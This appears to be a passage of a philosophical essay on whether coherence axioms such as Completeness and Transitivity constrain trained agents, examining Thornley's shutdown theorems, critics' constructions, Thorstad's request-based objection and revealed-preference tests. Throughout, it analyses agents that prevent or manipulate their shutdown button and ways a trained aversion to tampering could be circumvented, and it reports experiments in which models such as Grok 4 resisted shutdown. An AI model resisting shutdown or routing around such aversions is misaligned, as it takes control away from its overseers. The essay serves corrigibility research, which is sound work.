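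If the options are full trajectories, an agent can't be observed choosing X over Y and later Y over X. In a fixed, deterministic environment, the same state and action always lead to the same next state, so two different trajectories with the same start must first differ in an action. They remain different after that, because each contains its own past. The agent therefore chooses between them only at the step where they first differ, if it reaches that step.

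The same reasoning excludes a cycle among three trajectories. If X, Y and Z all separate at one point, the agent makes a single choice among them. Otherwise one of them, say Z, branches off while X and Y still share a path. To choose Y over Z, the agent must stay on the shared path at that point, and to choose Z over X it must leave. A deterministic policy cannot do both, so the agent never chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

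When the environment involves chance, two trajectories may separate because of luck, so the agent never chooses between them. Its actions lead to lotteries, and Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) contains the corresponding point about these. If outcomes are whole histories, the lotteries that follow two different actions have no outcome in common, because each history includes the action taken. Hibbard also observes that a utility function can express any complete and transitive ordering of a countable set of histories. The objection can therefore use numerical scores without losing generality, at least where histories are countable.

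AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives a simpler version of the construction, in which the agent's utility function ranks the history that actually occurred above every other. This is enough to explain one run in a deterministic environment. Unlike the deviation count, it doesn't cover what the agent would have done after a mistake or a different chance outcome.

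### How the objection developed

Philosophers worried that utility maximization could be empty in this way before anyone applied the objection to AI. In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Adrian Piper describes Sylvester, who wants to be a dentist, a poet and rich, and concludes that being a rich dentist would make him happiest. He then finds himself writing poetry and neglecting his practice, and regrets it. A defender of utility maximization could reply that his priorities must have changed, since he is writing poetry. Piper objects that this reply would make any action consistent with a person's priorities, so having consistent priorities would no longer constrain anyone.

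James Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996) considers a woman who chooses X over Y one day, Y over Z the next, and Z over X on the third. Dreier argues that her choices do not reveal intransitive preferences, because the Y she refused on the first day and the Y she took on the second were different options, if only in when they were available. Philosophers call this fine individuation, and Dreier recognized that it threatens to make the axioms trivial. His remedy was to ask the person whether she really distinguished the options in that way. This helps less with a trained agent, whose answers are just more behaviour to interpret.

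Decision theory itself does not rule out such distinctions. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017), a response to an argument by the philosopher John Broome, holds that the standard theory assumes the description of a decision problem already includes everything relevant to the agent. The theory therefore cannot settle whether that description is legitimate.

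In AI safety, the objection began as a reply to an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the option it started with and less money. Other violations of the usual axioms allow similar exploitation, so Yudkowsky expected highly optimized agents to look to us like maximizers of expected utility. Many readers added that such maximizers are dangerous.

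Shah argued in 2018 that every agent can be described as an expected utility maximizer. His examples included a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always takes whichever option has the label "A". Neither pursues a goal in any ordinary sense, yet each maximizes the expected value of some utility function over histories. He concluded that expected utility maximization does not imply goal-directed behaviour, and that an argument that such agents are dangerous requires a further premise about which agents people will build. He thought such a premise plausible and objected only to treating it as a mathematical result. He later granted that describing a system as an expected utility maximizer is informative to an observer who also knows what the system would do in other circumstances.

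Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) examined what the axioms could mean for an agent acting over time. In Ngo's example, a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley and a third $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller's preferences look cyclic if they concern where it is at each moment, but if they concern whole trajectories, it may enjoy round trips, and no sequence of actions is inconsistent. Ngo added that when an agent has imperfect information, its beliefs can also explain its actions, since an observer who sees a limited number of actions can always find some strange starting beliefs that would justify them. He thought Shah broadly right, and preferred an openly informal notion of goal-directedness to formal coherence as a predictor of behaviour. He later doubted his two definitions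 of preference, but not the general argument.

Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* gives a short version of the objection. All behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. Fernandez accepted this argument as sound but thought it overlooked an important connection between utility maximization and goal-directedness.

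Katja Grace made the most direct counterargument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She accepted that any behaviour could belong to a coherent agent, such as one that is indifferent between all outcomes, but pointed out that a consideration can make some behaviour less likely without making it impossible. She also argued that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on those an observer could invent for it.

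Grace's example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than $5 would have bought. An observer could suppose that the assistant likes agreeing to offers. But if it actually wants the user to have money and a good membership, and weighs these inconsistently, it or its makers have a reason to correct the inconsistency. Grace concluded that such pressures probably make agents more goal-directed, though she did not know how strongly. Her argument challenges how critics use the construction, not the construction itself, and it depends on there being real preferences inside the agent for the pressure to act on.

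The philosopher Adam Bales drew a more moderate lesson in 2023. He considered an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot and a penny to get an apple back. The agent might have transitive preferences despite appearances, if it values a banana most at time 1, a carrot most at time 2 and an apple most at time 3. Since an observer can adjust both the probabilities and the utilities, Bales concluded that we can't predict anything about what a system will do from knowing only that it acts as if maximizing expected utility. He proposed limiting the utility functions we attribute to advanced AI, using evidence about how developers train it or which goals are simple enough to be likely. He accepted that the argument then loses much of its appeal, which was that it needed so few assumptions.

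### The objection to the shutdown theorems in steps

These writers were mostly discussing expected utility, which the shutdown theorems do not assume, so the objection to the theorems needs its own statement.

1. Anyone applying the theorems to a trained agent must infer its preferences from its policy.
2. An ordering correctly describes an agent's preferences if, under that ordering, the agent never takes an action it strictly disprefers.
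3. The ordering may rank full trajectories, including the agent's own actions, in any way at all.
4. For every policy, some complete and transitive ordering meets these standards.
5. So no policy could show that an agent violates Completeness or Transitivity.
6. A condition that no policy could violate does not help to predict what an agent will do.
7. Therefore Completeness and Transitivity do not help to predict that a trained agent will manipulate its shutdown button.

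Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3 by either construction, and step 5 follows from steps 1 to 4. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject step 1, 2, 3 or 6. Grace in effect rejects step 1, since she thinks an agent can have preferences that its behaviour alone does not settle. Bales's remedy restricts step 3. Thornley's later definition of preference replaces step 2 with a stricter standard. This standard excludes total indifference for an agent that chooses reliably, but it still allows the deviation count.

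Step 6 is weaker than it looks, because a condition that excludes nothing by itself may exclude a lot when combined with others. If transitivity is the only condition, some ordering fits the even-day collector. But no transitive ordering fits it if its preferences must also concern only the number of facts and each of its choices must reveal a strict preference. So the conclusion follows only if the theorems' other conditions do not limit the permissible orderings in a similar way.

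## What that construction does to the three theorems

A shutdown theorem applies to an agent only if a single ordering meets all of the theorem's conditions. The deviation-count ordering meets Completeness and Transitivity for every policy, but it may fail another condition, in which case the theorem doesn't apply under that ordering. Checking the other conditions one at a time would show whether the ordering meets them.

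### Four different complaints

Someone who objects to a theorem's conditions may be making any of four complaints, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

- A condition is vacuous on a domain if no policy could violate it when preferences rank the things in that domain. Completeness is vacuous on full trajectories, because the deviation count supplies a complete ordering for any policy.
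- A condition may be unfalsifiable by the data at hand. Some policy would violate it, but nobody has yet seen the choices that would reveal this. An observer who has offered an agent research tasks only in pairs cannot have seen a violation that appears when three tasks are available.
- A condition may be false of a particular agent. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation is false of an agent that dislikes tampering with its button for its own sake.
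- A theorem may be invalid, which means that some agent could meet every condition while the conclusion is false of it.

The objection supports the complaint that the theorems' conditions are vacuous, but only for some of them. It gives no counterexample to any of the three theorems, so the proofs remain valid.

If every policy satisfies Completeness, a theorem that assumes Completeness covers more agents than it otherwise would, which is no problem in itself. But the ordering that makes an agent satisfy Completeness may also make it violate another of the theorem's conditions.

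### An agent that always leaves the button alone

Suppose the probability of a press is 0 after Prevent, 0.5 after Leave and 1 after Cause. An agent that values staying on at 5 and shutdown at 2, and cares about nothing else, scores Leave at 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5. Now suppose a different agent's policy is always to choose Leave, and we score its actions by the deviation count.

| | Prevent | Leave | Cause |
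|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a press | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Staying on worth 5, shutdown worth 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Deviation count for "always choose Leave" | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The first agent meets all six conditions of the First Theorem and chooses Prevent, as the theorem requires. The second agent's results on these conditions are as follows.

- Option Set Independence holds, because each lottery has a fixed score whatever else is available.
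- Transitivity holds for every deviation count. So does Completeness, although the First Theorem does not need it.
- Backward Induction concerns how an agent works out which lottery each action leads to. It doesn't restrict how the agent ranks lotteries, so an observer can ascribe it alongside any ordering.
- Better Chances holds, because a lottery's score is an average. Moving probability from Y to X raises the average exactly when X scores higher than Y.
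- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries holds for the same reason. Moving probability between two parts with equal scores leaves the average where it was.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation fails. Take two trajectories in which the button stays unpressed and everything else is the same, except that the agent chose Leave in one and Prevent in the other. The first scores 0 and the second −1.

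So the First Theorem does not apply to this agent under this ordering. Its conclusion would not bear on the agent anyway, because it concerns only agents that have a preference between the pressed and unpressed lotteries. The deviation count ranks the two equally, since the agent expects to follow its policy whether or not the button is pressed.

A small change to the first agent isolates the effect of the broken condition. The agent still values staying on at 5 and shutdown at 2, but it now loses 2 for any attempt to influence the button. Prevent then scores 3, Leave 3.5 and Cause 0. This agent clearly prefers to stay on, meets the other five conditions, and leaves the button alone. Thornley's theorem does not cover such an agent, as he notes when he considers training agents to dislike manipulation.

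### Preferences that never matter at the button

The Second Theorem assumes only Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, so it applies to the deviation count and its conclusion holds. But the informal step from that conclusion to shutdown fails.

If the earlier collector, which rests on day 1, works on day 2 and rests on day 3, may be shut down after two days or after three, it has four possible two-day trajectories and eight possible three-day trajectories. The two-day trajectories score 0, −1, −1 and −2. Of the three-day trajectories, one scores 0, three score −1, three score −2 and one scores −3. Among the 32 pairs of one short and one long trajectory, the deviation count ties in 10 and gives the collector a preference in the other 22.

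By Thornley's reasoning, an agent with so many preferences between trajectories of different lengths will often want to manipulate its button. But the collector's 22 preferences all concern how many departures a trajectory contains, and a press does not change that number. Suppose someone may press the button at the end of day 2. If the collector has followed its policy so far, it scores 0 whether it shuts down then or continues to day 3. If somebody forced it to work on day 1, it scores −1 either way.

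Thornley claims only that manipulation will "often" shift probability towards a trajectory the agent prefers. This is reasonable for an agent that wants facts, because an agent that keeps running usually finds more of them. But the claim depends on what the agent's preferences are about, and none of the three conditions determines that. The deviation count shows that discriminating between many trajectories is not enough, so a defender of the theorem needs the premise that a useful agent discriminates between them by something like the number of facts.

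### Pareto Indifference and the Third Theorem

Whether the deviation count meets Pareto Indifference depends on what the utility at each timestep measures. In Thornley's running example, it is the number of facts the agent finds. Suppose the agent finds 3 facts at step 1, has a chance to influence the button at step 2, finds 3 more facts at step 3 and shuts down at step 4. The list of utilities is ⟨3, 0, 3, shutdown⟩ whether it chose Leave or Prevent at step 2, so Pareto Indifference requires the agent to be indifferent between the two trajectories. The deviation count ranks the trajectory with Leave higher, so it violates the condition and the Third Theorem does not apply.

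A critic could restore the condition by defining utility as conformity, with 0 for each step at which the agent follows its policy and −1 for each step at which it departs. Two trajectories with the same list of numbers then contain the same number of departures, so Pareto Indifference holds. Patience also holds, at least in a broad sense, because the agent prefers ⟨−1, 0, 0, shutdown⟩ to ⟨0, −1, −1, shutdown⟩, accepting one early departure to avoid two later ones. The later gain is spread over two steps here, but Thornley points out that his proof works in that case too.

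All the conditions now hold, so the conclusion must too. The agent is indifferent between ⟨−1, 0, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨−1, shutdown⟩, because each contains one departure. By Transitivity, it prefers ⟨−1, shutdown⟩ to ⟨0, −1, −1, shutdown⟩. It would accept a departure at the first step in order to shut down at the second and avoid two departures later.

This is a willingness to give something up for shutdown, but the agent never faces that trade. The trade would arise only if following its policy now led to two departures later, and an agent that expects to keep following its policy doesn't expect any departures. At the first step, it chooses between 0 for following the policy and −1 for departing from it.

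The agent could face the trade if it expected someone to override its next two actions. The equal-penalty count would then favour causing the press, so it would no longer fit an agent that always chooses Leave. The version with shrinking penalties still fits, because it never lets avoiding later departures make up for an early one. The agent therefore isn't even minimally patient, and the Third Theorem doesn't apply to it.

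Thornley doubts that such an agent would be much use. His doubt is sensible when utility measures the facts an agent finds, but this agent is impatient only about departures from its policy. That policy could be to spend today building a better instrument so that it can find more facts tomorrow. Thornley acknowledges that his results are hard to interpret until utility corresponds to some specified quantity, and he expects the same concern to arise for many observable quantities. He is probably right about facts, money or finished tasks, but conformity to a policy is a poor choice of quantity because nobody can measure it without already knowing the policy.

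### An agent that meets every condition of the First Theorem

The deviation count avoids the First Theorem by violating one of its conditions, whereas total indifference, under which the agent weakly prefers every lottery to every other, avoids it while satisfying all of them. A totally indifferent agent satisfies Better Chances because it has neither of the two preferences that this condition links, and it trivially satisfies Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

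| Condition | Deviation count for "always choose Leave" | Total indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | holds | holds |
| Transitivity | holds | holds |
| Completeness | holds | holds |
| Backward Induction | compatible | compatible |
| Better Chances | holds | holds |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | holds | holds |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | fails | holds |
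| Pareto Indifference | fails if utility is facts, holds if it is conformity | holds |
| Patience, with conformity as utility | holds with equal penalties, fails with shrinking ones | fails |

Total indifference fits every policy in Thornley's original framework, so no policy there can violate the First Theorem's six conditions, even taken together. This result is stronger than critics usually claim, since it covers the indifference conditions as well as Completeness and Transitivity. The theorem is still true of the totally indifferent agent, but it yields no prediction because the agent has no preference between the unpressed and the pressed lottery.

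Thornley's premise that a useful agent is discriminating excludes total indifference, as does his premise that a useful agent is patient. Both premises are about what people want from an agent and are not axioms of rational choice. Each has consequences for shutdown only when combined with the assumption that the agent doesn't mind tampering for its own sake.

The content of the theorems therefore lies mostly in the indifference conditions and the usefulness premises. The proofs of the Second and Third Theorems still use both Completeness and Transitivity, but an observer who learns only that some complete and transitive ordering fits an agent's policy learns nothing about how the agent will treat its shutdown button.

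### What one reliable choice can refute

The conditions regain some testable content under the stricter definition of preference in Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). Preferring an option means reliably choosing it, and lacking a preference between two options means choosing between them at random. Total indifference then describes only an agent that chooses at random everywhere.

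Suppose that an agent reliably chooses Leave over Prevent when it believes it is in a shutdown-influencing state, and that it meets all six conditions.

1. If it prefers the unpressed lottery to the pressed one, the First Theorem implies that it chooses Prevent. It doesn't.
2. If it prefers the pressed lottery, the theorem implies that it chooses Cause, and the same reasoning gives a preference for Leave over Prevent. So its choice between these two alone would fit, and one has to see whether it also picks Leave over Cause.
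3. If it has neither preference, Better Chances implies that it has no preference between a higher and a lower chance of a press. The two indifference conditions and Transitivity extend this to the actions themselves, so it chooses between Leave and Prevent at random.

An agent that reliably chooses Leave over both alternatives therefore violates at least one of the six conditions. Some policies fail this test, but it tests the conditions jointly, along with the assumption about what the agent believes.

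Several explanations remain for the same choice. The agent may dislike tampering, as the deviation count implies. It may have a utility function with Armstrong's correcting term, which violates Option Set Independence. It may fail to connect its current action with what happens at the next step, which violates Backward Induction. Or it may believe that Prevent would not work, in which case the test did not apply.

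*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* also starts from the behaviour people want, but infers that the agent's revealed preferences are incomplete. Incompleteness alone can't explain why an agent reliably chooses Leave in the First Theorem's setting. A preferential gap between the pressed and unpressed lotteries gives the agent no reason to choose Prevent, but on Thornley's definition the agent would then choose among the actions at random. To get an agent that reliably leaves the button alone, he adds a cost to tampering and a condition that an agent won't accept a cost to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. Someone who likes every flavour on a prize wheel equally well would not pay a dollar to bias the spin. Tampering is free in the First Theorem's setting, so this condition doesn't apply.

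Developers can narrow down the explanations for an agent's choice by changing the situation. An agent that thinks Prevent would fail should change its choice once it learns that Prevent works, while an agent that dislikes tampering should not. Each test again relies on assumptions about the agent's other preferences and beliefs, so the results make some explanations less likely without singling one out.

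### Whether developers could rely on a trained aversion

If the simplest explanation of always choosing Leave is that the agent dislikes tampering, developers might just train agents to dislike it. Thornley calls such a dislike a terminal reason to leave the button alone, as opposed to a resource-preserving reason, such as not wanting to waste time on the button. The deviation count gives the agent a terminal reason in his sense, so the critics' construction leads to an escape route he had already described. He doubts that developers could rely on it, because a trained aversion may be too narrow or too weak.

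No simple formula determines which actions count as manipulation, so the agent may learn a list of forbidden methods instead of the general idea. In the example above, the penalty of 2 would then apply only to the methods on the list. Preventing a press by a new method, such as persuading another agent to block the button, would score the full 5, against 3.5 for Leave.

The aversion may also be too weak. With the penalty of 2, the agent chooses Leave as long as staying on is worth less than 6. If every opportunity in training is worth less than that, it always chooses Leave during training. If it then finds an opportunity after training that makes staying on worth 50, Prevent scores 48 and Leave scores 26. In general, the agent prefers Prevent when the reduction in the probability of a press, multiplied by the extra value of staying on, exceeds the penalty. The Third Theorem makes both problems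 worse, because a patient agent may be willing to give up a lot early on to search for new methods, or to override its aversion for a large later gain.

In his 2025 paper, Thornley gives more general grounds for doubt. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour, and agents may learn the wrong lesson even from the right rewards. Developers can't check which lesson an agent has learned, and the agent may begin to work against them partway through training. He also argues that an aversion to resisting shutdown is more complicated than it looks, because it depends on what people want. For example, an agent resists shutdown if it avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user.

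These arguments are good reasons not to rely on a trained aversion alone. They don't show that such aversions usually fail, and Thornley expects developers to use them as a line of defence. He prefers to train agents to satisfy simpler conditions, which he thinks are easier to instil. That seems plausible, but it is partly an empirical claim about how training generalizes, so someone who distrusts training to instil the aversion can reasonably ask for evidence that it would instil these conditions.

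The same example shows why the critics' construction offers developers no reassurance. A deviation-count ordering is never too narrow or too weak, because its author builds it from everything the policy would do. For the agent with the penalty of 2, the ordering ranks Leave highest in ordinary situations and Prevent highest when staying on is worth 50. A developer could write down the second part only by already knowing that the agent will block its button.

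### When a request is part of the history

Thorstad thinks the First Theorem leaves out the most important part of the situation, which is that someone asks the agent to shut down. He compares this to walking his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but would rather drop it once Thorstad tells him to. In Thorstad's terms, the theorem describes the agent's unconditional preferences, but shutdown depends on its preferences conditional on a request. He therefore adds an earlier step at which a person may make a request, and that request can change the agent's beliefs or the trajectories it is comparing.

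Suppose the request leads the agent to believe there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe if it keeps running, and it values the catastrophe at −100. Staying on is now worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5, and shutdown is still worth 2. Prevent scores −5.5, Leave −1.75 and Cause 2. With these values, a chance of about 3% is enough to make the agent prefer shutdown. All six conditions still hold, and the theorem correctly implies that the agent will choose Cause. Thorstad connects this to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine treats human behaviour as evidence about what people want, and notes that the approach has critics.

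The effect on trajectories matters for an agent that cares about respecting human wishes. Suppose the agent doesn't mind tampering as such, but subtracts 4 from the score for trying to prevent a press that someone has requested. After the request, Prevent scores 1, Leave 3.5 and Cause 2, so the agent chooses Leave. It violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, but only after a request.

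Behaviour can help tell these two effects apart. Suppose the operator explains that the request is a routine test of the button and that nothing is wrong. An agent that was responding only to evidence of danger goes back to scores of 5, 3.5 and 2 and chooses Prevent, while an agent that respects requests still chooses Leave.

Thorstad replies to Thornley's worry about training that developers need to instil a special aversion to manipulating buttons only if their agents would otherwise be willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. He accepts that an agent may not always do what people want, but he thinks this is far from ignoring an emphatic warning about an existential catastrophe. He compares the agent to his dog, which does not always obey him but won't eat him.

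This is a good objection to treating the First Theorem by itself as evidence that advanced AI will resist shutdown. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation is a substantive assumption about what an agent cares about, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to be true. But Thornley is mostly asking how confident developers can be, so he only needs to assume that they can't rule out an agent being indifferent to human requests. Thorstad is concerned with requests to stop a catastrophe, while Thornley also wants an agent to leave its button alone in ordinary cases, where the reasons for a request may be weak or unstated.

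The argument about respect for requests also has a gap, because it protects the button only after someone has made a request. Until then, the agent in the example scores Prevent at 5 and Leave at 3.5, so it would disable the button in advance. It would even have some reason to stop people from making the request, since a request lowers its best available score from 5 to 3.5. Thorstad could answer that an agent that really cares about human preferences would care about what people would ask for, as well as what they have asked for. I think this is right, but it requires the agent to have learned something much closer to the complicated human preferences that Thornley doubts training can instil.

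Experiments on existing models partly support each side. In the study by Schlatter and colleagues, Grok 4 still resisted shutdown 67% of the time when the instructions made clear that shutdown came before the current task, but only 2% of the time when they gave it priority over "literally any other instruction". When the DeepMind researchers told three leading models that shutdown would lead to their replacement by a more capable system, resistance disappeared. So requests do change what models do, as Thorstad's argument requires, but the size of the change depends on the phrasing, roughly as one would expect if the models had learned a narrow form of compliance. Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from one task, in which nothing harmful was at stake and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the remaining resistance.

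## Limiting what may count as an outcome

The objection works only if an observer may rank full trajectories in any way, including by the agent's own actions. One reply is to let preferences rank only something coarser, such as the number of facts the agent ends up with. Some policies then fit no complete, transitive ordering except total indifference, so Completeness and Transitivity again rule something out. Anyone who gives this reply has to say which coarser things preferences may rank, and why a trained agent's preferences should rank only those.

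### The candidate domains

A narrower preference domain might include only final states of the world, or only amounts of some resource, such as facts or money. Or it might include only how far the agent achieves its goal at each timestep, together with the time of shutdown, as in Thornley's Third Theorem.

Each choice of what counts as an outcome forces the agent to treat certain trajectories alike. Suppose two trajectories of the fact-discovering agent differ in only one respect: which archive holds the facts at the end, the order the agent found them in, or whether it once tried to block its shutdown button, failed, and left no trace. The table shows which of these differences the agent could care about under each choice.

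| Preferences rank | Which archive holds the facts | Order of discovery | Failed attempt on the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectories | yes | yes | yes |
| Final states | yes | no | no |
| Total number of facts | no | no | no |
| Facts per timestep and time of shutdown | no | yes | no |
| Final states and the agent's treatment of the button | yes | no | yes |

The last row, a mixed domain, is close to a proposal by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. His *Consequentialism & corrigibility* distinguishes preferences over future states from all other preferences. An agent with only the first kind compares courses of action by the state of the world after they end, ideally long after. An agent with other preferences may also care about what happens along the way.

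Byrnes illustrates the difference with an example of Yudkowsky's. A diner with a pineapple pizza pays a cent to swap it for a mushroom pizza, then another cent to swap back, and so on. After 100 swaps he has the pizza he started with and a dollar less. Yudkowsky treats this as self-defeating. Byrnes points out that the diner may not care about pizza and may enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen, in which case he has spent the dollar on entertainment.

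Suppose we rule out the waiter and let the diner's preferences concern only the pizza he ends up with and the money he has left. A complete, transitive ordering on which he always prefers to have less money still fits every swap. To show that he is irrational, we must also assume that he would rather keep the cent. A narrower domain therefore often needs a second assumption, about whether more or less of something is better, before the axioms exclude anything.

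Byrnes doesn't want to build agents that care only about future states. He thinks such preferences conflict with corrigibility, because people want to stay in control throughout. An AI that cared only about whether humans were in control at the end could take control now and hand it back later. In his sketch of a safer paperclip maker, the AI scores each plan on how many paperclips there will eventually be and on how well it fits the idea that humans remain in control, then combines the scores. He calls it an open question how an AI would learn that idea and what it would do where the idea no longer clearly applies.

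A commenter on Byrnes's proposal argued that even full trajectories leave out something important. Suppose an AI likes it best if its operator never presses the off-switch, next best if the operator presses it and the AI turns off, and least if the operator presses it and the AI stays on. This AI obeys the switch, but it has a reason to keep the operator from using it. On the commenter's view, whether an operator can turn off an AI depends on what would happen if the operator wanted to, and a single trajectory contains only what did happen. If this is right, the full-trajectory domain is so wide that the axioms have no content, yet it still can't express everything people want from a shutdown button.

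### A toy theorem about final states

A toy theorem in the AI safety literature makes the reply precise for final states. Time moves in steps, and the current state and the agent's action determine the next state. The policy may depend on the state and the time. Only the final state has value. The theorem states that some policies are optimal only if all final states are equally valuable, in which case every policy is optimal.

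Suppose a machine can move between any two of three rooms, A, B and C, in one step. Its policy is always to stay where it is. Let a, b and c be the values of ending in A, B and C.

1. If the machine is in A just before the last step, it can end in any of the three rooms. It stays in A, so a must be at least as high as b and c.
2. If it is in B, it stays there, so b must be at least as high as a and c.
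3. If it is in C, it stays there, so c must be at least as high as a and b.
4. The three values must therefore be equal.

No other values on final states make this policy optimal. Setting b higher than a and c is enough to explain a machine that always walks to B. A machine that stays put in A and B but walks from C to A is an intermediate case, because its choices require a and b to be equal but allow c to be lower. The theorem excludes exactly those policies whose choices require all final states to have equal value.

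The argument depends on what the machine would do from each room. An observer who saw only one run, starting in A, could explain it by supposing that the machine likes A best. The theorem therefore concerns policies, which specify what the machine does in every state, so a record of past behaviour is rarely enough to apply the theorem.

Optimal choices can require two final states to have equal value even when the rooms are not all connected and the choices come many steps before the end. Suppose the machine can enter either of two halls from both the garden and the cellar, and it takes the left hall from the garden and the right hall from the cellar. If both choices are optimal, the two halls must be worth the same. A hall is worth as much as the best final state the machine can reach from it, and an optimal machine goes on to such a state, so the final states it reaches from the two halls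 must also have equal value. Chains of such equalities can link final states that never appear in the same choice.

A weaker version of the theorem also holds when the machine makes small mistakes, which matters because few trained agents are exactly optimal. Suppose each choice the machine makes is at most 1 unit of value worse than its best option. If it stays in A, b can exceed a by at most 1, and if it stays in B, a can exceed b by at most 1, so the two values must be close but need not be equal. However, the proof fails if the machine cannot tell which state it is in, because the value of a state then no longer determines what the machine should do there. Most agents that people would want to shut down will be in that position.

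The theorem shows only that a machine with an excluded policy is not steering towards a final state that it ranks above the others. The machine may still be rational. It may dislike walking, or it may have preferential gaps between the rooms and stay put by default.

### Rewarding earlier steps

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that earlier steps have no value of their own. Suppose ending in A is worth 0, in B 5 and in C 10, and the machine also gets 11 for every step on which it stays put. With two steps left, a machine in A gets 22 by staying for both. If it walks to C on either step, it gets 11 for the other step and 10 for ending in C, for a total of 21. Each walk gives up 11 and can improve the final state by at most 10, so the machine stays in the worst room.

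The same method can make any policy optimal over any fixed number of steps. It rewards the policy's action at the last step by more than the final states can differ in value. It then works backward, rewarding the action at each earlier step by more than the total value of what follows can differ. The shrinking penalties in the deviation-count ordering have the same effect.

Rewards at a few earlier steps weaken the constraints on behavior less. If the agent's goals concern only where it is at noon and at midnight, its choices in the hours between can still be inconsistent. So Completeness and Transitivity exclude more policies the further the agent's choices are from the things it cares about. An agent that behaves consistently only when we attribute to it preferences about its immediate actions is probably either not pursuing a distant goal or pursuing one badly.

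### Writing the route into the final state

A critic can also make an excluded policy optimal without rewarding any earlier step. Suppose a machine can reach either of two prize rooms, A and B, from a building's front door or its side door. It goes to A from the front door and to B from the side door. If only the room matters, both choices can be optimal only if the rooms are worth the same.

Now suppose the final state includes the route. Room A is straight ahead from the front door, and room B is straight ahead from the side door. A is worth 5 and B is worth 4, and a final state is worth 3 more if the machine reached the room by going straight ahead.

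| | Ends in room A | Ends in room B |
|---|---|---|
| Came in by the front door | 5 + 3 = 8 | 4 |
| Came in by the side door | 5 | 4 + 3 = 7 |

The machine's choices are now optimal, and all the value still attaches to final states. But there are four final states instead of two, and the machine never chooses between the same pair at both doors. The theorem's proof requires paths that separate and then merge, so that the machine can face the same choice from two directions, and paths never merge if every state includes its own history.

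A defender of the theorem can refuse to count such descriptions as states, but actual final states contain traces of their history, including log files, memories and footprints. In the discussion of Byrnes's proposal, a commenter argued that because physics is reversible, an agent could rank a final state by whether it appears in a highly ranked trajectory, and would then act much like an agent with preferences over trajectories. Restricting outcomes to fully detailed final states therefore hardly narrows the domain. The defender needs coarse states, such as "the machine is in room A", and the mathematics doesn't determine which features a coarse state should leave out.

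### How economists test for utility maximization

Economists have a test of this kind that works because they make definite assumptions about what shoppers want. Sydney Afriat proved the central theorem in the 1960s. Krishnamurthy's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) presents the theorem as a way to find out whether a machine is maximizing a utility function.

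The observer records the prices the agent faced on several occasions and how much of each good it bought. A utility function rationalizes the record if, on every occasion, the agent could not have afforded anything with higher utility than what it bought. The utility function must be strictly monotone, meaning that more of any good, with no less of the others, is always better.

According to Afriat's theorem, such a utility function exists if and only if the record satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference. The record violates the axiom exactly when some of its purchases can be arranged in a sequence with two properties. When making each purchase except the last in the sequence, the agent could have afforded the next one instead. When making the last, it could have bought the first for strictly less than it actually spent.

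Suppose a research agent gets 12 units of computing time a day and uses them for searches and experiments. On day 1 a search takes 1 unit and an experiment takes 2. On day 2 a search takes 2 units and an experiment takes 1.

| | Day 1: searches, experiments | Day 2: searches, experiments | Cost of day 2's purchase on day 1 | Cost of day 1's purchase on day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record that passes | 8, 2 | 2, 8 | 18 | 18 |
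| Record that fails | 2, 5 | 5, 2 | 9 | 9 |

In the first record, the agent could not have afforded either day's purchase on the other day, so the choices are consistent. One utility function that rationalizes them is min(s + 2e, 2s + e), where s is the number of searches and e is the number of experiments. On both days the agent reaches the highest value it can afford, which is 12. Many other functions also rationalize the choices.

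In the second record, the agent buys more of whatever costs more. On day 1 it could have bought day 2's purchase plus three extra searches. If its utility function is strictly monotone, it prefers that larger bundle to day 2's purchase. It chose day 1's purchase instead, so it must rank day 1's purchase strictly above day 2's. The same reasoning about day 2 implies the reverse ranking, so no strictly monotone utility function fits the record.

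Krishnamurthy requires strict monotonicity partly to exclude a constant utility function, which would fit any record of choices. There must also be at least two goods, since with only one, any monotone utility function fits an agent that spends its whole budget. Even with these restrictions, no finite record could show that an agent's utility lacks continuity or concavity, because if some monotone utility function fits the record, a continuous and concave one does too.

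These assumptions are natural for shoppers, but applying the test to a machine takes more work. In *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020) designed a test for whether an enemy radar adapts its signals by maximizing utility. A drone varies its manoeuvres, which play the part of prices, and observers record how the radar responds. Unlike a shopper, a radar has no obvious budget, so they had to construct one from its tracking errors. A radar that failed their test might still be maximizing utility over quantities they had left out.

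### Which differences may matter

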